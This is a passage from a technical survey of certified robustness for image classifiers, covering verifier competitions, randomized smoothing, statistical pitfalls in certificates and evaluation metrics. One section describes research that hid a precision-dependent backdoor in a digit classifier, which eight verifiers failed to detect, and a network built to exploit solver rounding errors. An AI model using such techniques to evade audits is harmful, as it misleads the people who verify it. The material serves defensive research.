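The largest network, VGG-16, is not the hardest to certify. Some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves few hidden units undetermined. The transformers are much smaller, but their operations are harder to bound. The benchmark's designers had reduced the number of layers, replaced one type of layer, and limited the change to 1/255, one step on the 256-level brightness scale, yet more than a third of the problems stayed undecided. Here and in the two photograph benchmarks, the designers had also removed the inputs that simple linear bounds could settle, so the undecided shares overstate the difficulty of a typical input.

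Verifiers do much better on networks that have learned to be easy to verify. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss an attacker can cause, in place of the ordinary training loss. Surprisingly, the best methods compute that bound with interval propagation, the loosest of the techniques above, often mixed with the loss under an actual attack. The 2026 competition included networks trained this way, and their designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

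| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The timeouts make the comparison in the first two rows uncertain. The attacker may fail on any number of the undecided images, from none to all, so the standard network withstands attack on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though the standard one is easier to certify.

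In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared four training methods, each with the best settings found by an automated search. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, newer methods had improved more than earlier papers suggested. At 8/255 progress has stalled, and plain interval training is still among the best choices for high ordinary accuracy. Every method did worse when they chose its settings on separate validation data instead of the test set, so they concluded that choosing settings on the test set, a common practice in this field, inflates the results.

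### When the proof does not cover the running program

Verifiers can have bugs. In 2026 the competition's organisers marked at least one result wrong for eight of the 13 tools, including one from α,β-CROWN, though for some tools the cause was a faulty counterexample rather than a false proof. Bugs can also go unnoticed. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, against 123 for the winner. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly every input with a known counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but a program that always printed "proved" would have earned the same score. Two other benchmarks include planted counterexamples or problems with known answers to help detect false proofs.

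Rounding causes a different kind of failure, because the proofs above assume real numbers but computers keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ is 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Mixed-integer solvers often lack this protection, and Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that exploited their rounding errors. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, three verifiers that rely on such optimisation still missed it, while those that only propagate bounds caught it.

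Careful rounding makes the proof valid for the ideal network, but the program in use may compute different outputs. Szász and colleagues showed this by hiding a backdoor in a digit classifier. They added a few units that compute sums like the one above, whose results depend on the precision or the order of the additions. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another had one of these accuracies when it processed images one at a time and the other when it processed ten at a time, on the same software and graphics processor. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none of the ten detected the precision backdoor.

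These networks were sabotaged on purpose, and an ordinary network is unlikely to change so dramatically. The finding matters most when the auditor does not trust the network's source, or when the proven margin is so small that rounding could erase it. The competition has had to handle such borderline cases, because earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly to overturn another tool's proof.

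No general fix exists for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues show that interval propagation is sound for it if the program always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error, may also work. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for Lipschitz certificates. Until verifiers model the deployed program, the claim's classifier field should specify the arithmetic the proof assumes, and an auditor should check that the deployed precision, software library, hardware and batch size are consistent with it.

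## Certifying one input with randomized smoothing: a probability over noise

A verifier analyzes the calculations inside a network, so the computation it needs depends on the network's size and design. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. It certifies the majority vote of the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, not the network itself.

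Let $f$ be the network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to return when random noise changes the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon) = c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise adds a separate normally distributed number, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every coordinate of the input. The noise level $\sigma$ has to be the same for all inputs. Let A be the leading label and $p$ its vote share, the probability that $f$ returns A on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved that if $p > 1/2$, then $g$ returns A at every input closer to $x$ than

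$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back into $z$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$, so a noise level of 0.5 and a vote share of 99% give a radius of 1.16. Distance is Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could move a single value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8 of the 256 brightness levels each.

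The theorem holds for any $f$, but a network trained without noisy images usually misclassifies them, and its vote shares are then too low to give a useful radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained $f$ on images with the kind of noise used for smoothing.

### Why a vote share implies a radius

Suppose there are two labels and the attacker moves the input by $\delta$. The noisy copies are now centred on $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. The vote still goes to A if $f$ returns A on a noisy copy with probability above one half.

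All that is known about $f$ is that the region where it returns A contains a share $p$ of the old cloud. The worst possible $f$ places this region where the new cloud is thinnest compared with the old one. At a point $z$, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x) - \|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it grows with that distance. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Any other region with the same share of the old cloud swaps some of these points for points beyond the boundary, where the ratio is higher, so its share of the new cloud is larger. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933 to design hypothesis tests.

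Since the worst region contains a share $p$ of the old cloud, its boundary lies at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, which leaves A with a vote share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The guaranteed share is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, an attack of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the vote. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 1.16 and 39% at length 1.3.

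No method can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because $f$ could be the worst-case classifier. Knowing more about $f$ may allow a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose vote is the same at every input, even though the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at one of them.

With more than two labels, using the runner-up's vote share $p_B$ gives a larger radius, $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$. If A has 45% of the vote and no other label has more than 10%, this radius is 0.29 at $\sigma = 0.5$, while the simpler formula gives no certificate. Most papers still use the simpler formula, which replaces $p_B$ with its largest possible value, $1 - p$.

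### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent label as a guess for A.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes $k$ for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the label's true vote share, with a failure probability of $\alpha = 0.001$.
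4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

The lower bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. It is the smallest vote share at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would still have a probability above $\alpha$:

$$\underline{p} = \inf\{p : \Pr[\text{Binomial}(n, p) \ge k] > \alpha\}.$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower bound on the true share is 0.98899. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.98899) = 2.290$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.290 = 1.145$, slightly below the 1.163 that a true share of exactly 0.99 would give.

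If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound solves $p^{100{,}000} = 0.001$, which gives 0.99993 and a radius of 1.906. No input can get a larger certificate at this noise level and sample size. Even a network that returned the same label everywhere, whose true radius is infinite, would get 1.906. The table shows how the radius depends on the number of copies:

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
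|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 1.232 |
| 10,000 | 1.106 | 1.599 |
| 100,000 | 1.145 | 1.906 |

The ceiling rises very slowly. Reaching $4\sigma$, which is 2.0 here, takes about 218,000 copies in full agreement, and $5\sigma$ takes 24 million.

Classifying the noisy copies takes most of the computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 such photographs takes about 1,500 GPU-hours. The certificate is still valid with fewer copies if their number is fixed in advance, and the radius often shrinks only modestly. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies typically reduces the radius by about 20%. In the table, going from 100,000 to 1,000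 copies reduces it by 14% when 99% of the copies agree, but by 35% when all agree.

### What the 0.1% covers

If the vote share is $p$, the vote is certain to be constant within a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The certificate can be wrong only when an unlucky draw of noise makes the estimate $\underline{p}$ larger than the true share.

The value of $\alpha$ therefore refers to repeated runs on the same input. If we run CERTIFY many times with new noise, keeping the photograph, the network and the noise level fixed, at most one run in 1,000 returns a false certificate in the long run. The real rate is often lower, since a certificate based on an overestimate of $p$ can still be true if $f$ is more robust than the worst case.

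This differs from several quantities that people might take it for:

- It is not the share of inputs that are unsafe. CERTIFY could abstain on every photograph in a collection and still have $\alpha = 0.001$.
- It is not the probability that an attack succeeds. If the certificate is true, no attack within the radius can change the vote. If it is false, some change within the radius does so, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.
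- It is not the probability that the label is wrong. In one ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the vote over 10,000 copies gave the wrong label for 30% of photographs, although $\alpha$ was 0.001.

It is also not the probability that a certificate is false once CERTIFY has issued it. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that a confidence level guarantees nothing about an individual result once that result is known. Suppose there are only two labels and the guessed one has a true vote share of 0.499. CERTIFY then abstains in at least 999 of 1,000 runs, but every certificate it issues is false. The number of false certificates in a whole test set depends on how many inputs are like this one, and estimating it needs a separate calculation.

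### The vote that users receive

The certificate concerns $g$, the result of a vote over infinitely many copies. A deployed system can run only a limited number, so Cohen and colleagues use a second procedure, PREDICT, to label inputs. It counts the votes for the two most frequent labels and tests whether chance could explain the lead. If the lead is large enough, it returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, again over the noise. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, it abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

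An attacker can cause these abstentions without violating the certificate. If the attacker moves the input with a certified radius of 1.145 by 1.1, the certificate guarantees that A still wins, but possibly with only 54% of the vote. With 100 copies and two labels, PREDICT needs at least 67 votes for one label, so in this worst case it would abstain more than 99% of the time.

A stricter certificate avoids this by requiring a vote share of at least $q$ throughout the radius, which shortens the radius to $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \Phi^{-1}(q))$. For the same input and $q = 0.8$, the radius falls to 0.72, and PREDICT would almost always answer within it. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses a version of this formula for controllers that act over several steps.

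### How the guarantee gets lost

The 0.1% applies to one planned run, and three common shortcuts break that condition.

Rerunning CERTIFY until it returns the desired radius raises the chance of a false certificate. Suppose an auditor needs a radius of 1.145 and the true vote share is just too low for it. Each run then has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate. The chance of at least one is up to 1.0% over 10 runs, 9.5% over 100 runs, and 63% over 1,000 runs. An auditor who plans ten runs can set the failure probability of each to 0.01%, which keeps the total to at most 0.1%.

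Another shortcut is to use the same noisy copies both to choose the label and to bound its vote share, as the basic algorithm in the paper by Seferis and colleagues does. The harm is small for a single vote. In a near tie, either label could win by accident, so the chance of a false certificate can double to about 0.2%, but in a lopsided vote the difference is negligible. The harm grows with the number of options. If an auditor tests 20 networks on the same input and reports the one with the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate can reach 2%.

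The remedy is to use one sample to choose and another to certify, as CERTIFY does. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to a system that recognises copies of known images, follows the same rule. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* also allows a bound that covers all the options at once.

The third shortcut is to recompute the bound as the votes come in and stop as soon as it is high enough. Checking four times can raise the failure probability to as much as 0.4%. If the true share is exactly at the required threshold, an auditor who checks after every vote and keeps sampling is certain to issue a false certificate eventually, because random fluctuations will at some point push the bound above the threshold. The auditor also can't add more copies and test again if 100,000 turn out to be slightly too few, because, as Voráček notes, the first test has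 already used the entire allowed failure probability.

### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

A confidence sequence solves both problems. It gives a new interval after every vote, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all of the intervals contain the true share, so the auditor may check them as often as they like and stop at any time. Voráček gives two ways to build a confidence sequence.

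The first looks only when the number of copies is a power of two, $2^k$, and gives that look a failure probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$ however many looks there are. At the 17th doubling, which is 131,072 copies, the look has a failure probability of about three in a million. With 99% agreement and $\sigma = 0.5$, it certifies a radius of 1.140, only slightly less than the 1.147 from a single planned test.

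The second uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each vote. Each candidate share $p$ has its own game, with odds that would be fair if $p$ were the true share. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$, or 1,000, is at most $\alpha$, so the auditor can rule out $p$ when the wealth in its game reaches 1,000. The gambler always splits the money according to the votes so far. If the first 13 votes all agree, the wealth in the game for $p = 0.5$ is about 1,270, which rules out that share and every lower one. A test planned in advance would have needed 10 votes, so being able to stop at any time requires three extra copies here.

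Voráček compared both with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn and divides $\alpha$ equally among the four attempts. The table shows the average number of copies per image needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image can be certified at a given radius:

| Radius | Betting | Powers of two | Horváth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 531 | 635 | 1,976 |
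| 1.25 | 2,169 | 2,557 | 3,593 |
| 2 | 2,130 | 2,670 | 4,623 |

The savings compared with 100,000 copies are large because most images are far from the threshold, but they apply only to a yes-or-no question about one radius. Estimating the vote share to within 0.01, to report the largest possible radius, still takes almost 200,000 copies per image.

Voráček also tightened the Clopper-Pearson bound. A vote count can take only $n+1$ values, so the bound usually fails less often than $\alpha$ allows. His version adds a random number $W$ between 0 and 1 and fails with probability exactly $\alpha$. When all votes agree, the bound becomes $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$, so a typical $W$ of 0.5 raises the ceiling on the radius from 1.906 to about 1.92. But if $W$ is below 0.001, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. One run in 1,000 on such an input thus returns an absurd certificate, which the guarantee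 allows. Redrawing $W$ until the radius looks better would be another form of the rerunning mistake.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

The radius that uses the runner-up's share needs bounds on several vote shares at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, argue that earlier work, including Voráček's, divided $\alpha$ incorrectly among these bounds. The standard correction gives each of the $c$ labels a failure probability of $\alpha/c$, which is one in a million for ImageNet's 1,000 labels when $\alpha = 0.001$. Delattre and colleagues' method uses a first sample to group the unlikely labels, so that with three groups, for example, each bound gets $\alpha/3$.

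The criticism doesn't affect the simpler radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$ or the confidence sequences for a single share. Whether it applies in other cases depends on how the labels are chosen. If a separate sample has already fixed the leading label and the auditor takes the highest of the other labels' upper bounds, it is enough to split $\alpha$ evenly between the leader's lower bound and the upper bounds, because only the true runner-up's bound has to hold. This argument fails when the same votes determine the leader, so the stricter correction is then the safe choice.

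Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of the network runs. They approximate the network near the input by a linear function, derive an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise, and draw the votes from that distribution. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The Clopper-Pearson bound they apply to the simulated votes limits only the sampling error, though they describe the result as a formal guarantee. If the approximation gives a vote share of 0.99 and the network's true share is 0.95, the certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ will be close to 1.16, while the theorem supports only 0.82. More simulated votes would not reveal the gap. The same concern applies to methods such as *RRISE* that train a model to predict the radius.

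### Rounding errors

Rounding can affect smoothing certificates as well as computed ones. A computer rounds each sum of input and noise, and the rounded values can carry traces of the original input. An unusual base classifier could respond to these traces, so its vote might change within the certified radius.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a verifier. It proposes interval arithmetic with outward rounding as a defence. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) could not reproduce the same group's attack on smoothing certificates. One possible reason is that the attack evaluated the noisy vote many times while refining its perturbation, so an unlucky draw would eventually look like a success. Proving a certificate false requires a confidence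 bound on the vote at the altered input, computed from new noise. The paper still regards floating-point error as a real problem and proposes a smoothing procedure that stays valid despite it.

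## Scoring a test set: certified accuracy as an average of certificates

A certifier produces one result per input, and papers usually summarise these results as the certified accuracy of a whole test set. For $m$ inputs with labels $y_i$ and certified radii $R_i$, it is the mean of scores that are each 0 or 1:

$$\text{certified accuracy at } r \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } R_i \ge r\big].$$

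Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. They tested 500 photographs, and about 245 scored 1. The rest have no guarantee of a correct answer within that radius. On about 165 of them, the smoothed classifier was wrong or abstained even without an attacker. On the remaining 90 or so, it was right, but the certified radius was below 0.5.

The percentage doesn't show which photographs are in which group. Two classifiers that each have a certified accuracy of 49% might have no certified photographs in common. An auditor who cares about particular photographs needs the list of individual results, which the certifier has already computed.

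### Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly after every allowed change, which makes it 100% minus the adversarial risk measured on the test set. Every input with a true certificate and a correct label counts towards it, and every input that counts towards it also withstands any particular attack. The averages are therefore in the same order:

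$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under a particular attack}.$$

For the classifier on the line, with the certifier that proves half the true distance and the attacker who only pushes upwards, the three values are 80%, 85% and 90%. Ordinary accuracy is also an upper limit on robust accuracy, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged.

The robust accuracy of a real network is unknown. The ImageNet classifier with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has 67% ordinary accuracy, so its robust accuracy at that radius is between 49% and 67%. The classifier uses a noise level of 0.25, and with 100,000 noisy copies of each input, no certified radius can exceed 0.95. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is therefore 0%, and its robust accuracy there could be anywhere from 0% to 67%.

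Cohen and colleagues also attacked this classifier to see how much of the gap comes from weak certificates. For photographs that it labeled correctly with a certified radius $R$, they searched for successful attacks at distances beyond $R$. They succeeded on 17% of the photographs within $1.5R$ and on 53% within $2R$. So for about half the photographs, the certified radius is more than half the true radius. For the other 47%, either the true radius is larger than $2R$ or the attack was too weak to find a closer adversarial example. These rates can't be turned into an accuracy at a fixed radius, because each photograph has its own $R$.

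### Noise errors across many inputs

With randomized smoothing, some of the certificates in the average may be false. Each run of CERTIFY has failure probability at most $\alpha$, so over $m$ inputs the expected number of false certificates is at most $\alpha m$. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is false is also at most $\alpha m$. If the noise is drawn independently for each input, as it normally is, all the certificates hold with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^m$, which is slightly better than the union bound's $1-\alpha m$.

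| | 500 ImageNet photographs | 10,000 CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false certificates at $\alpha = 0.001$ | at most 0.5 | at most 10 |
| Chance that all certificates hold, by the union bound | at least 50% | no information |
| The same, with independent noise | at least 61% | at least 0.005% |
| $\alpha$ needed for all to hold with 95% confidence | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |

The last row is 0.05 divided by $m$. The figures for CIFAR-10 describe the worst case, in which every image has the full 0.1% chance of a false certificate. For most images the chance is much lower, but a bound of 0.001 on each image's failure probability is not enough to prove that all 10,000 certificates hold.

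Making $\alpha$ much smaller reduces the certified radius only slightly. With a noise level of 0.5 and 100,000 copies, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.000005 reduces the radius from 1.145 to 1.137 when 99% of the copies agree, and from 1.906 to 1.834 when all of them agree. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy barely depends on $\alpha$. An auditor who has kept the vote counts can apply the smaller value without running the network again.

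Joint confidence matters if people will rely on individual certificates in the list. If they only need the percentage, a few false certificates do little harm as long as their number is bounded.

### Approximate certified accuracy

Cohen and colleagues define approximate certified accuracy as the share of test inputs that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at radius $r$. They reserve "certified accuracy" for the share on which the smoothed classifier is actually correct throughout the radius, which is the robust accuracy here. Many later papers drop the word "approximate".

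Their appendix converts the approximate figure into a proper lower bound. Let $Y$ be the number of inputs that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies. Some of these may be inputs on which the smoothed classifier is not in fact correct throughout the radius. Each input of this kind has a chance of at most $\alpha$ of being counted in $Y$, so the number of wrongly counted inputs has a mean of at most $\alpha m$ and a very small variance. Bernstein's inequality, which limits a sum of independent quantities by using their variance, then gives an upper bound on that number. Subtracting it from $Y$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\rho$ over the noise, the share of inputs on which the smoothed classifier is correct throughout the radius is at least

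$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{Y}{m} - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}} - \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the failure probability for one input and $\rho$ is the failure probability for the whole percentage. With 500 photographs, $\alpha = \rho = 0.001$ and an approximate certified accuracy of 49%, the bound is 48.0%. With 10,000 images and an approximate certified accuracy of 61%, the bound is 60.8%.

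Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and approximate figures against the radius for their 500 ImageNet photographs, using these values of $\alpha$ and $\rho$. The curves almost overlap, and they reported only the approximate figure from then on. That is reasonable, since one percentage point equals five photographs. A direct calculation gives an even smaller correction. The chance of more than four false certificates among 500 is below 0.02%, so with more than 99.9% confidence, at least 241 of the 245 certificates hold, or 48.2% of the photographs.

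The bound holds for each radius separately. Dividing $\rho$ by seven makes it hold at seven radii at once. The bound also treats the 500 photographs as fixed, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty about photographs outside the test set, which is larger.

The correction is valid only if $\alpha$ limits the probability of a false certificate for each input, and some papers that report certified accuracy don't meet this condition. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a second network to predict the vote counts directly from the image. They put the predicted counts into the usual formula for the radius and reported an approximate certified accuracy, with a speedup of nearly 600 times. Their average certified radius was 5 to 10% below the one from real votes. They acknowledge that the second network overestimates some radii and underestimates others. These errors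 partly cancel in an average, so a similar average doesn't show that the individual certificates are true.

### A different classifier for each radius

Cohen and colleagues trained one ImageNet classifier for each of three noise levels. These are their certified accuracies, with ordinary accuracy in the column for radius 0:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
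| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The summary table lists only the best result at each radius, which is 49% at 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. No single classifier achieves all four. The classifier that reaches 12% at radius 3.0 uses a noise level of 1.00. It gets 38% at radius 0.5 and has an ordinary accuracy of 44%, compared with 49% and 67% for the classifier that does best at radius 0.5.

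The summary table also wrongly attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to the noise level of 0.50 and lists an ordinary accuracy of 57% beside it. With 100,000 copies, that noise level cannot certify any radius above 1.906, and its certified accuracy at 2.0 is 0% in the full results. The 19% belongs to the noise level of 1.00, so the correct ordinary accuracy is 44%.

Picking the best noise level for each radius is a fair way to compare training methods. It shows how well a method can do when the radius is fixed before the classifier is built. The combined results don't describe a system that someone could deploy. The system can't simply switch to the best noise level for each input, because the proof assumes the same noise at the original input and the altered one. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) note in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that early attempts to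 vary the noise level by input usually broke the proof, and that sound versions have appeared since.

### Differences between classes

CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 1,000 test images each, so certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the average of the ten classes' certified accuracies. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) computed these for a smoothed classifier at radius 0.5. Certified error was high for cats and dogs and relatively low for cars and ships, and ordinary error followed the same pattern. Networks trained on adversarial examples had similar weaknesses, so the disparity is not specific to smoothing.

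Part of the explanation may be that cats and dogs look alike, but smoothing can also disadvantage a class by itself. Suppose a base classifier on a line returns label 1 inside a stretch of length 0.2 and label 0 everywhere else. The table shows what happens at the centre of the stretch as the noise level rises, and at an input of class 0 so far away that all 100,000 noisy copies agree:

| Noise level | Vote share of label 1 at the centre | Radius at the centre | Certified radius far away |
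|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 68% | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.15 | 49.5% | label 1 is gone | 0.57 |

At a noise level of 0.15, the smoothed classifier returns 0 everywhere. If most inputs belong to class 0, the average certified radius has tripled by then. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this shrinking of decision regions and finds that narrow regions vanish first. In its experiments, the average certified radius rose until the noise level was somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, then fell because of the vanishing regions.

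*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) compares groups using each input's smoothing radius as a stand-in for its distance to the decision boundary. The radius is only a lower bound on that distance, so a group with smaller radii isn't necessarily easier to attack. Attacking inputs from both groups would help show whether it is.

Reporting certified accuracy by class requires no extra runs of the network, only enough test images. The 500 ImageNet photographs are far too few, since they can cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training can also target the weakest class. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives an upper bound on the worst class's error from a matrix that records how often the smoothed classifier mistakes each class for each other class. The paper claims this is the first such bound for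 smoothed classifiers, and its method penalizes the matrix's largest eigenvalue during training.

### Average certified radius

Certified accuracy is measured at a chosen radius, so papers often report the average certified radius as a single score for all radii. Each test input contributes its certified radius if the predicted label is correct and 0 otherwise. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them adapted the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius, although certified accuracy did not improve at every radius.

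The trouble is that a classifier which always returns the same label can score very well. Sun and colleagues prove that it can reach any average certified radius, given enough noisy copies, because the ceiling on the radius keeps rising with their number. They compare it, on a test set with two equally common labels, with a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly at every input. The noise level is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The last row extends their comparison to the usual number of copies:

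| Noisy copies | Always the same label | 90% correct votes everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, although neither classifier has changed. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier ranks first by a wide margin even though it mislabels half the inputs. Certified accuracy at radius 1 would reverse that ranking, with 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other.

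This happens because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises very steeply near 1. Raising the correct label's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 noise levels to an input's radius, about as much as raising it from 0% to 76%. An input contributes nothing until its correct label gets more than half the vote, so small improvements below that point don't affect the score.

To find out whether this matters for real training methods, Sun and colleagues built one that neglects hard images on purpose. Partway through training on CIFAR-10, it discards every image whose vote share is below a threshold, which at a noise level of 0.5 removes a fifth of the training set. It then shows the network the easiest remaining images more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. The table compares this method at a noise level of 0.5 with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best earlier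 method by average certified radius:

| Training method | Average certified radius | Ordinary accuracy | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Their method has the highest average certified radius and the lowest ordinary accuracy of the three. Compared with plain noisy training, its accuracy is 9.4 points lower without an attacker and 2.8 points lower at radius 0.25, but higher at every radius from 0.5 upwards. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that the best earlier methods made over noisy training, depending on the noise level.

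The field has still made progress, as Sun and colleagues agree, and certified accuracy at radius 1.5 has tripled. Their own ablation, which added the changes one at a time, also supports ignoring hard images more than their argument suggests. At noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5, discarding those images with no other change left ordinary accuracy almost the same and raised certified accuracy at every radius they list. The loss at small radii appeared with the other changes, or at a noise level of 1.0. The average certified radius cannot distinguish this kind of improvement from one that sacrifices accuracy on hard images.

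Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements. If everyone uses the same number of copies and the same $\alpha$, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius. If the number of copies varies, they suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test set, measured with about 100,000 copies. Anyone can then calculate the expected certified accuracy for another setting without running the network. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at a noise level of 1.0 with only 100 copies and $\alpha = 0.01$ requires a vote share of about 0.81. In their model, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images reach that share, compared with a certified accuracy of 36.5% with 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$.

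One classifier is better than another in every setting only if it has more images above every vote share from one half upwards. Often neither classifier does. At a noise level of 0.5, Sun and colleagues' model has the highest average certified radius of the seven they compared, but it is the worst for vote shares below 0.75.

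## From the test set to the population

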